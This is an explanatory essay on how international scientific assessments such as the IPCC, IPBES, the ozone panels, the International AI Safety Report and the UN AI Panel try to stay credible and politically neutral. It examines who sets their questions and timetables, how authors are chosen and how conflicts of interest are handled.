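# Keeping international scientific assessments of AI risk credible and politically neutral

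## The panels compared, and what credibility and neutrality mean

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge the existing research on a question for policymakers in many countries, without doing new research. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments. A similar intergovernmental platform, IPBES, assesses biodiversity and ecosystem services, meaning the benefits people get from nature. Three expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. There are now two comparable efforts on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which published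 its first report in July 2026.

All the panels have to satisfy two groups with conflicting demands. Governments need an assessment they will accept, since a finding that many of them reject is of little use as common ground in a negotiation. Readers need one that governments have not distorted to suit themselves. Governments that help draft an assessment are more likely to accept it, but outsiders who know about their involvement are less likely to trust it. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, treats this as the central dilemma for any body that links science to policy: heavy government involvement can compromise the science, while complete isolation can leave the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke has faced this problem from the government side, negotiating on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

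AI assessments have a third interested party: the companies that build advanced systems. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, before the UN AI Panel existed, that much of the newest data on these systems belongs to those companies. Commercial and legal concerns can influence what they share.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

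The standard vocabulary comes from research on environmental advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argued that expert information influences decisions only if its audiences find it credible, legitimate and salient. Credible information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimate information comes from a fair process that took account of the values and concerns of different parties. Salient information is relevant to a choice that somebody faces and arrives in time to inform it.

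An assessment can fail on any one of these alone. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s as a failure of relevance. Its experts pursued questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored the assessment. The early IPCC had a legitimacy problem because participants from developing countries began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and concerns.

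Other cases are harder to classify. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science, which favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected it. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) attribute the rejections to differing economic interests and entrenched policy positions. That may well be right, but a rejection alone does not show whether a government found the process unfair, doubted the evidence or disliked the conclusion.

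A measure that improves an assessment in one respect often harms it in another. If policymakers join the drafting, experts learn which questions matter, so the assessment becomes more relevant, but its findings start to look like the product of politics. Separating the experts from policymakers has the reverse effect. Admitting only established specialists can protect a body's scientific reputation, but the people it leaves out may regard the assessment as unfair. Some measures help in every respect. Cash and colleagues give the example of bringing scientists from developing countries into an assessment that northern institutions dominate. These scientists supply missing knowledge and raise questions that matter to more governments, and more countries come to see the result as partly theirs.

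An assessment can also get around the conflict by involving different people at different stages. The US National Assessment of climate change first gathered regional groups of interested people to help set its agenda, then moved to more selective work by experts. This let outsiders influence which questions were studied, where their influence did the least harm to the findings.

The evidence for this framework comes from fields far from AI, so it is fair to ask how far to trust it here. Cash and colleagues studied groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. The groundwater case is the clearest. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials supplied the questions for a model of the aquifer, federal and university scientists built it under peer review, and a local water district and an agricultural adviser relayed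 messages between the two groups. Several Texas districts had no such intermediaries. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to restrict pumping but had no model to persuade the people who would have to pump less.

The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of cases, in places that may have differed in other ways. An aquifer under a few American states is also a much easier setting than a negotiation among some 190 governments. Cash and colleagues had found no formula for balancing the three attributes. A later peer-reviewed article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), states the claim more cautiously, describing what makes such efforts "more likely to be effective". The framework is a good checklist of ways an assessment can fail, but it cannot predict which assessments will succeed.

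It also treats credibility as a matter of what the audience believes. Most readers cannot check climate models or AI safety tests for themselves, so they judge by who took part, what procedure they followed, and whether the organisation has been right before. But a distinguished list of authors can make an assessment believed even if it doesn't deserve to be. For judging how an assessment works, it is more useful to call it credible only if readers have good reason to believe that its findings follow from the evidence. Legitimacy does depend on acceptance, because it means that governments and publics accept the process as fair to their interests and views. Comparing a draft with the published text, or counting errors, helps to settle whether an assessment is credible. A state's walkout is evidence about legitimacy, but by itself it is very little evidence about whether the findings are true.

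### Four meanings of "politically neutral"

Almost every body of this kind claims to be non-political. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, a UN Innovation Network web page about the panel's first report, describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". Phrases like that can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about these bodies comes from people using the same word in different senses.

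A panel is **free of government control** if no government can order, veto or reword its findings. The UN AI Panel claims this kind of neutrality. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, neither the UN nor its secretariat reviews or approves the panel's findings. The IPCC lacks this neutrality by design, since governments are its members and approve its summaries.

A panel is **balanced in membership** when its authors come from a wide enough range of countries, disciplines and outlooks that no bloc can dominate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN AI Panel, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Anyone can check the members' nationalities, but their range of opinion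 is much harder to measure, and a mix of nationalities does not guarantee a mix of opinions.

A policy-neutral assessment may describe options and their consequences but does not recommend one. The usual formula is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which the IPCC (2010) used in a statement of its goals. The IPCC (1998) also adopted principles under which reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. An IPCC author can therefore estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions but must not recommend introducing one.

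The General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel nearly the same formula, and keeping to it is not easy. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel's second thematic brief said that a country's choice of technology should depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. It added that countries could adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, "thus enabling sovereign AI". The panel recommended no law, but a minister would reasonably take this as advice, and sovereign AI is a political goal.

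Evidence alone cannot settle how much economic growth to give up to make a disaster less likely, or how to weigh privacy against security. A report is **even-handed between contested values** if its selection of topics, tone and emphasis do not implicitly settle such questions for the reader. This kind of neutrality is the hardest to write into rules, because any selection of topics reflects somebody's view of what matters.

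The first version of the AI Safety Report met one of these standards but, according to at least one government's nominee, missed another. Its rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), required neutrality on policy issues and ruled out policy recommendations, and the interim edition of May 2024 made none. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel nevertheless recorded a dissent, which Pouget and colleagues quote, out of concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". The lack of recommendations does not answer that complaint. The report covered only risks, and many countries care at least as much about the benefits. However, the governments at Bletchley had asked for a report on risks, and one dissent among some thirty representatives does not prove a slant.

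The same confusion appeared in the negotiations over the UN AI Panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts, and wanted governments to keep a loose link to the panel for administrative and governance guidance. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides could fairly have said they were defending neutrality. Developing countries would have meant that no group of countries should dominate the panel, and the Global North that no government should steer it.

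### The five bodies

The older panels and the newer ones differ most in who has the last word on the text.

| Body | Who owns it | Who writes | Who approves the final text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 member governments, meeting in plenary | Experts, many of them government nominees | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | Full assessment every five to seven years |
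| IPBES | Member governments, meeting in plenary | Expert teams for each assessment | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | About three years per assessment |
| Ozone panels | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | Experts in three panels: science, environmental effects, technology and economics | The experts themselves | Main assessments at least every four years |
| AI Safety Report | The UK government, which commissioned it and hosts the secretariat | A writing team of more than 30 under an independent chair | The chair | Roughly once a year |
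| UN AI Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | The panel itself | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |

The **IPCC** dates from 1988 and is open to every member country of the UN and the World Meteorological Organization. Governments make the major decisions in plenary, including those about the rules. Experts write the long underlying report, other experts and governments review the drafts, and governments then approve the short summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. According to a secretariat paper (IPCC, 2026), the panel has amended its core principles only twice since adopting them in 1991, in 1998 and 2013, although it has revised the detailed procedures more often. A new review began in 2026.

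**IPBES**, which governments established in 2012, follows the same general plan with more flexibility. Member states help define each assessment at the start and approve its summary at the end. In between, a 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversees the scientific work. IPBES authors draw on indigenous and local knowledge as well as peer-reviewed research, which broadens the evidence but makes it harder to reconcile.

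The **ozone panels** serve the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with the narrow purpose of phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information that the panels provide. Governments commission the work and decide how to respond to it, but they do not negotiate the wording of the experts' findings.

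The **AI Safety Report** began at Bletchley Park, where the governments present backed a report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as an inspiration. The main difference is that, under the rules of February 2024, the chair has the final decision on the scope, the writing group and the wording. Governments nominate representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, and members who still disagree at the end can have their views noted in the report.

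The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations on the advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, and no government approves the text. The project still has close institutional ties to the UK government, which has hosted it from the beginning. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home.

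The **UN AI Panel** took longer to set up. Member states agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled its terms on 26 August 2025, in resolution A/RES/79/325. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

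The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, but excludes military uses. The panel presents its annual report at a UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first of these conferences in Geneva, and the next annual report is due for the second, in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports, members can publish thematic briefs on subjects they choose. They announced the first brief on 21 September 2026, in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, and the second followed on 22 November.

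Governments gave up control of the panel's findings but kept other kinds of influence. The General Assembly appoints the members, can put its views to the co-chairs up to twice a year, and may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues on its present terms. Governments did not, however, set the panel's working rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. Oweke reports that negotiators for the UN AI Panel could not agree on such matters and adopted a vague resolution instead, which left the panel to write its own procedures while already working on its first report. A week after that report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection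 has force because a promise of independence is hard to check without written rules.

The UN's choice also went against some of the available advice. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work between a broad, slow UN assessment with deep government involvement, on the IPCC model, and a separate, faster expert report on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might weaken the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN already had a lighter model in its committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought it worked partly because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economics, conditions that do not hold for AI.

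Velasco and colleagues disagree, calling an independent expert panel a good choice because its members can diagnose problems while staying separate from policymaking. Velasco has a stake in the panel, as head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates its secretariat. The panel has published one preliminary report and two briefs, so it is too early to say who was right.

The division of labour has partly come about anyway. The 2026 AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. But both AI bodies now publish on the authority of experts, as the ozone panels do, and neither has the formal government approval that commits states to an IPCC summary. Bengio also chairs one and co-chairs the other, so if the two agree on a contested point, that is somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected bodies.

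### The steps of an assessment

These bodies differ, but they do their work in roughly the same order, and governments, companies or colleagues can apply pressure at each step.

1. Governments, a chair or the experts themselves set the questions, the scope and the timetable.
2. Somebody chooses the authors and decides what to do about their conflicts of interest.
3. The authors select the evidence and write a draft, and outsiders review it.
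4. The authors agree on findings, state how confident they are and report what they still disagree about.
5. At the IPCC and IPBES, governments then approve the summary. The ozone panels and the two AI bodies publish without that approval.
6. Readers find mistakes that the checks missed, and the body has to correct them.
7. Critics allege bias, or a state rejects the findings or leaves, and the body has to respond.

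## Setting the questions, the scope and the timetable

Governments can influence an assessment before anyone starts writing it. If the outline omits a subject, the assessment body is unlikely to recruit specialists in it, and reviewers who check the text for errors will not catch the omission. A sound report can also arrive too late for the decision it ought to inform. IPCC member governments control both the outline and the date. For the panel's current, seventh assessment, they settled the main outlines in early 2025 but have disagreed about the dates since January 2024.

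### How the IPCC decides what to cover

The IPCC calls this stage scoping. For the current assessment, it began in Istanbul in January 2024, when governments chose the main reports: one on the physical science of climate change, one on impacts and adaptation, one on mitigation (limiting climate change), and a synthesis of all three, due by late 2029.

Governments and observer organisations then nominated experts to draft the outlines. According to the IPCC (2025), they made 2,210 nominations for 240 places, and half the places could come with funding for people from developing countries and economies in transition. The experts met in Kuala Lumpur for five days in December 2024, mostly in closed session. Some worked for governments but attended in a personal capacity.

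Participants started with nine topics that cut across the three reports. The IPCC's elected scientific leaders had picked these by drawing on a survey of governments, earlier plenary discussions, consultations with scientists and gaps in the previous assessment. The topics included finance and solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). Participants added three more, including tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly.

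Governments met in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 to consider the draft outlines. The main public record of that closed meeting is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025), written by reporters who were in the room. IPCC rules require governments to "agree" an outline, which is less strict than the line-by-line approval required for a summary. Several delegations asked the meeting not to negotiate every phrase, but it nearly did. The IPCC invited nominations for authors only after governments had agreed the outlines, and the authors first met in Paris that December.

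The authors therefore work under headings that other people negotiated. When Saudi Arabia asked how authors would use the outline, Winston Chow, a co-chair of the impacts group, replied that it should guide them but not influence their findings. The headings affect which specialists the IPCC looks for and how much space a subject gets, even though they can't determine a result.

### What governments changed in the outlines

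The clearest changes were in the physical science report.

| Subject | Draft outline | Agreed outline |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping points | Second item in a chapter title | Last item in the title, after "critical thresholds", with a footnote defining the term |
| Carbon sinks, such as forests and oceans | "vulnerability, efficacy and limits, of carbon sinks and pools" | "carbon sinks and pools" |
| Plain-language chapter summaries | Included | Deleted, with encouragement to write clear executive summaries |
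| Causes of climate change | "and their causes" in two chapter titles | Unchanged, although Saudi Arabia asked for its removal |

Saudi Arabia and India pressed hardest on most of these points, and they gave scientific or procedural reasons. Saudi Arabia argued that tipping points needed more research before the IPCC assessed them, and India objected to singling them out. India also said the plain-language summaries would compete with the summary for policymakers and would themselves need line-by-line approval. This procedural objection is fair, since journalists might well quote the plain version more than the negotiated one. Belgium replied that scientific magazines routinely publish such summaries.

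Economic interest is the rival explanation. Saudi Arabia depends heavily on oil exports, and a chapter on the limits of carbon sinks is in effect about how much fossil fuel the world can burn. Delegates' recorded requests cannot establish their motives, but another argument at the same meeting gives some indication. Governments were also planning guidance on how countries should count carbon dioxide removed from the air or water in their national emissions accounts. France and Norway objected to a separate volume on removing it from bodies of water because the technology was immature. Saudi Arabia wanted the volume and said that neither feasibility nor environmental effects should count. It was therefore willing to include a possible remedy despite the kind of uncertainty it had cited for leaving out a danger of warming.

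France and Norway had the opposite preferences, which are easier to reconcile because governments have good reason both to want a poorly understood danger assessed and to stop countries from claiming credit for a technique that nobody can measure reliably. India objected to both the separate volume and the emphasis on tipping points, so concern about uncertainty explains its position better than it explains Saudi Arabia's.

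Some government amendments improved the coverage. Japan and a group of mostly tropical countries got tropical cyclones included after the co-chairs had at first declined to list them. The Maldives and Timor-Leste secured a mention of ocean acidification. The contested changes did not remove much. Tipping points are still in the outline, and the agreed wording does not stop authors from discussing the limits of carbon sinks. It will not be clear whether they write less about them until the report appears.

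### The dispute over the timetable

The argument about dates concerns the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Its results help shape the next round of national climate targets. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 summit in late 2028. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes an expert who said that failing to deliver the IPCC reports in time would be a "major historical break" and would weaken the agreement.

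At Hangzhou, the scientists leading the three reports proposed finishing all of them in time. The EU, the UK, Japan, Australia, Chile, Nepal, Malawi and Chad supported the proposal, as did Jamaica on behalf of other small island states. India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa wanted a slower schedule, and Kenya asked for more flexibility. The United States was absent for the first time in the IPCC's history. By the Bangkok session in March 2026, China and Russia were also arguing for more time, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

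Countries that want a slower timetable say that scientists in developing countries need time to publish research the IPCC can use, and that small government teams can't review several long drafts at once. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an account sympathetic to these countries, also reports an argument of principle. India maintained that the IPCC's work goes beyond monitoring one climate process, and Saudi Arabia rejected a work plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, denied that the schedule was rushed. Luxembourg argued that the schedule should be compared with that of the fifth assessment, because the pandemic had delayed the sixth.

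The burden on small delegations is real, but it doesn't fully explain the call for delay. If it did, the poorest countries should be leading that call, yet Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that the groups representing the least developed countries and small islands pushed for 2028. Oil money doesn't explain everything either, since Kenya is in the slower camp and is not a major exporter. Governments in that camp probably have different reasons for wanting the same dates.

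The Hangzhou meeting ended with a partial decision. India and South Africa rejected a compromise that would have added a month or two to the timetable. Jim Skea, the IPCC chair, then proposed that governments agree the outlines, start recruiting authors and postpone the decision on the timetable, and they did. By then the meeting had run more than 30 hours over, and many of the smallest delegations had left. Australia was the only country remaining from the South-West Pacific. Many developing countries were therefore absent for the final decisions, although governments had disagreed about how to include them.

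A longer compromise timetable also failed at Lima in October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). The dispute then spread to the budget, when Saudi Arabia objected that a routine paragraph taking note of future budgets would prejudge the timetable. Carbon Brief covered the continuing deadlock a week later in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

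Skea left the timeline off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session because he saw no sign of flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India, China and others got it restored on the first day, although some delegations had no instructions on it and others had not come. The IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026), which the secretariat compiled during that session, set out the history of the talks, but governments again made no decision.

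By the meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, the sixth attempt, Bomzan reports that delegates had reduced seven proposals to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports due before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
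| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

Governments barely disagree about the physical science report. They disagree mainly about the other two, which cover damage, adaptation and cutting emissions, and so bear more directly on what countries should do. Even the fastest options would deliver those two after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so they could inform only its political conclusion.

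Skea suspended the Addis Ababa meeting without agreement on the timetable or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described the result as a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online and agreed a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

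Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later dates have already got some of the delay they wanted, without persuading anyone. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a minority can delay a decision just by continuing to disagree.

IPCC cycles last about seven years and stocktakes come every five, so their timetables will not stay aligned. Governments noticed this in 2017 and considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping its length and adding special reports. The group they set up to choose among these options ended in deadlock.

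### A schedule fixed by treaty

The ozone panels avoid this argument because the Montreal Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years. A country that dislikes what the science may show can't delay the assessment by refusing to agree to a date, because it has already ratified the treaty that sets the deadline.

The parties also put specific questions to the panels. In 2018, after researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, were unexpectedly rising, the parties asked the science panel to report on the increase, and the technology and economics panel to look into possible sources. For the 2022 assessment, they asked how solar radiation modification might affect the ozone layer. At Hangzhou, several countries wanted that subject kept out of part of the IPCC outline. A narrow question about one physical effect is easier to accept than an open-ended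 discussion of the technology.

Assessment by question works for the ozone treaty partly because the treaty has a narrow purpose and its parties know which decisions they face. AI has no comparable treaty. A four-year interval would also be far too long for AI unless governments could ask for extra reports in between, as the ozone parties do. The main weakness of this approach is that the parties may avoid asking about something awkward, so the panels need permission to raise new developments unasked.

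### The UN AI Panel's scope and calendar

The UN AI Panel has a fixed deadline and cannot cover military uses, but its members decide most of the rest. Excluding military uses probably made the panel easier to create, since states guard military information closely and already discuss autonomous weapons in another UN forum. But the same model can find security flaws for a bank or an army. The panel can assess how good the model is at this, but not how armed forces might use it, so anyone who takes its annual report for a full account of the dangers of AI will underestimate them. The exclusion is at least public, so readers can allow for it, whereas they would have to compare drafts to notice that a heading in an IPCC outline had been softened.

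To be ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the panel had to publish its report less than four months after its members first met. The IPCC had needed about thirteen months to get from its Istanbul meeting to agreed outlines. Because the conference date was already set, nobody could delay the AI report by arguing about timing, and delegates had it when they met, but the schedule left little room for outside review. Governments also control how long the experts have, because they choose the conference date. The second Dialogue comes only about ten months after the first.

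Within those limits, the members choose their own subjects. This protects them from the kind of bargaining seen at Hangzhou, but it also makes them solely responsible for what they leave out. Their first brief was on loss of control over AI, and critics who think the panel favours catastrophic risks may ask why that subject came first. Without a published procedure for choosing topics, the panel can only ask them to trust its judgement.

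The panel's founding resolution left such procedures to the members. The rules for choosing topics would have to state who may propose a subject, how members choose between proposals, and what happens when a minority thinks the majority has neglected something important. If members write these rules after work has begun, they can already guess which subjects each rule would favour, which makes even sensible rules easier to attack.

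Leaving governments out of it did have an advantage, because a government that is losing an argument about one report can try to win it by changing the rules for all of them. When the IPCC reviewed its procedures in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia asked for a rule that "external factors" should not affect the timing of reports. Carbon Brief noted that this could refer to the stocktake.

A fixed publication date prevents deadlock, but it can force experts to publish before the evidence is ready. If governments approve the outline, they have a reason to take the report seriously, but each of them can also weaken or delay it. Experts who set their own agenda can respond quickly to new developments, though they may mistake their own interests for the world's. A reasonable arrangement would be to fix the publication date well ahead, let governments submit questions without giving them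 a veto, and have the experts make the final choice of questions and explain it.

### Ranking topics in public

A published method for ranking topics would let the panel explain its choice of topics. The panel would first invite proposals from governments, researchers, companies and the public, and ask each proposer to name a decision that the assessment could inform. Staff would merge duplicates. Members would then score every topic separately, before any discussion, against criteria published in advance. After discussing the results, they would score the topics again and publish the final ranking, the spread of scores and the topics they rejected. They could depart from the ranking if they gave a written reason. Conservation scientists have long used a similar procedure of anonymous scoring, discussion and rescoring to identify emerging threats to biodiversity.

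When a panel scores topics to rank them, the order can depend on how it weights the criteria. Suppose members score each topic from 1 to 5 on the severity of the possible harm, the amount of new evidence and the urgency of a decision. Loss of control over AI gets 5, 2 and 3, and job losses get 3, 4 and 4. With equal weights, job losses rank first by 11 points to 10. If severity counts double, loss of control ranks first by 15 to 14. No experiment can show which weighting is right, so the panel should publish its weights before anyone sees the scores.

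The evidence criterion lowers the ranking of dangers that few people have studied, much as Saudi Arabia's argument would have kept tipping points out of the IPCC outline. A panel could instead use evidence only to decide how much to write about a topic, so that a severe but poorly understood risk still gets a short, frank entry. Lobby groups could flood the call with identical proposals, so the number of submissions should not affect a topic's score.

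## Choosing authors and managing conflicts of interest

A ranking of topics depends on who gives the scores, so a panel that publishes its method still has to explain why it chose its members. Choosing them is difficult because the people who know a subject best often earn their living from it. A toxicologist who has spent a career testing insecticides may well have worked for a company that sells them, and experts on the newest AI models mostly work for the companies that built them.

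Assessment bodies usually distinguish a conflict of interest from an opinion. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in 2011 after an outside review in 2010, covers financial and professional interests that could impair an author's objectivity, but exempts sincere views that the author does not stand to gain from. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* applies to study panels run by the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. Panel members sign a statement about their conflicts, but the statement leaves out bias because the partnership considers it too subjective to judge. A panel whose members all share the same outlook can therefore pass every conflict check.

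### Four ways to choose authors

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, selects from the nominees. For the seventh assessment it selected 664 of 3,771. IPBES uses a similar method, except that its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors and at most a fifth of those selected can be nominees of organisations other than governments.

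A government that nominates scientists finds it harder to dismiss the report they write. The selectors can also correct for nominations that lean too heavily on rich countries or one discipline, but they can choose only from the names they receive. A government can leave out scientists it finds awkward, and a small environment ministry may not know whom to ask. Observer organisations can nominate scientists whom governments leave out. When the US government stopped taking part in the IPCC in early 2025, a group of American universities nominated scientists through the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society with observer status. Governments may still influence authors after selection, since researchers have found that IPCC authors favour comments from their own governments.

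The parties to the Montreal Protocol nominate experts to its technology and economics panel, and many members of the panel's technical committees come from companies that make, use or replace ozone-destroying chemicals. These members know which chemicals a factory or farm can do without, but they may also have an interest in how quickly a product is phased out.

The UN AI Panel began with an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Anyone could apply without government backing, which helped people whose governments would never nominate a critic. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 seats, so whoever read the applications had a great deal of power. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. All three run their own AI programmes.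 The Secretary-General then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names, which delegates could approve or reject but which gave them no alternative candidates.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence but also complained that the selection had not been transparent. That complaint has some merit, because the published criteria do not show how the reviewers weighed one applicant against another. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. A different Secretary-General will then be able to propose an entirely new panel.

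The chair of the AI Safety Report selects its writing group. This is the quickest method, and it makes one person answerable for the result, but a chair in a hurry will tend to recruit people they already know. In the interim edition that the UK Government published in May 2024, the secretariat thanked five British organisations for their feedback, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. This is unsurprising for a project run from London, but it suggests whose worries the writers heard most often. The government nominees on the advisory panel help to balance this, but they comment on a draft that others have written.

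### Pesticide companies and the pollination assessment

In 2014, IPBES was preparing an assessment of pollinators and food production. Its authors had to judge how much harm neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, do to bees. Two of the authors worked for Bayer and Syngenta, which made neonicotinoids. Axel Hochkirch, a conservation biologist, and two colleagues objected in a letter to the journal *Nature* that December. They argued that IPBES needed rules on who could be an author, and that employees of companies with a stake in the findings should not be lead authors.

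IPBES defended the appointments in the same journal a few weeks later, arguing that it had chosen both scientists for their own expertise and that the rest of the team and the outside reviewers would guard against any bias. However, the authors were already at work when IPBES's member governments adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in January 2015.

The conflict of interest was more serious than having two company scientists in a team of 77 experts suggests. Authors work in chapter groups of about a dozen, and one of the two belonged to the group that wrote about the causes of pollinator decline, including pesticides. But company scientists also have relevant knowledge. Regulators rely heavily on safety tests that the manufacturers carry out, and few people outside the companies know those tests as well as the toxicologists who run them.

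The summary that governments approved in February 2016 reported a wide range of harm to pollinators in controlled experiments, but described the few realistic field studies as conflicting and the long-term effects on populations as unresolved. This doubt was probably genuine, though a suspicious reader might think it convenient. A large field trial published in 2017 found harm to honeybees in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany. Bayer and Syngenta paid for much of that trial, although an independent research centre ran it.

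The objection was still a good one. A reader in 2016 who saw the word "unresolved" and then noticed the authors' employers had reason to wonder whether those companies had influenced the wording. IPBES could have avoided this suspicion by consulting the two toxicologists without making them authors.

### Industry experts and methyl bromide

The ozone technology panel has relied on industry experts since it began, and its early record is the best argument for doing so. Many users of halons, ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers, thought them indispensable. The fire-protection engineers, military users and suppliers on the panel's halon committee found that substitutes and better management of existing stocks could meet most needs. Developed countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994, before they gave up any other main ozone-destroying chemical.

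Methyl bromide caused much more trouble. Farmers injected this gas into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 but could ask for "critical use" exemptions. An applicant had to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. A committee of the technology panel evaluated each request and made a recommendation to the parties, who then decided.

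In the first round, the parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. The United States asked to continue its use in 2005 at 39% of its 1991 level and was allowed 35%. The parties exempted about 13,400 tonnes in total for eleven countries, two thirds of it for the United States.

Both sides criticised the committee. Its members came from farming and fumigation as well as from universities and governments. It relied on growers for much of the evidence about whether alternatives worked in their fields, and growers had an obvious reason to report that the alternatives failed. Brian Gareau, a sociologist who attended the negotiations, has argued that the exemption process let the economic interests of American strawberry growers outweigh protection of the ozone layer. Countries whose requests the committee cut complained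 instead that it applied general assumptions to farms with their own soils, pests and climate. In November 2004 the parties revised the committee's procedures, including its rules on disclosing interests and explaining its recommendations.

The exemptions shrank. The American exemption fell from over 9,000 tonnes in 2005 to a few hundred in 2016, its last year. It ended over a decade later than the treaty's deadline implied, and nobody can say how much of the delay came from the committee's membership and how much from the parties, who made the final decision.

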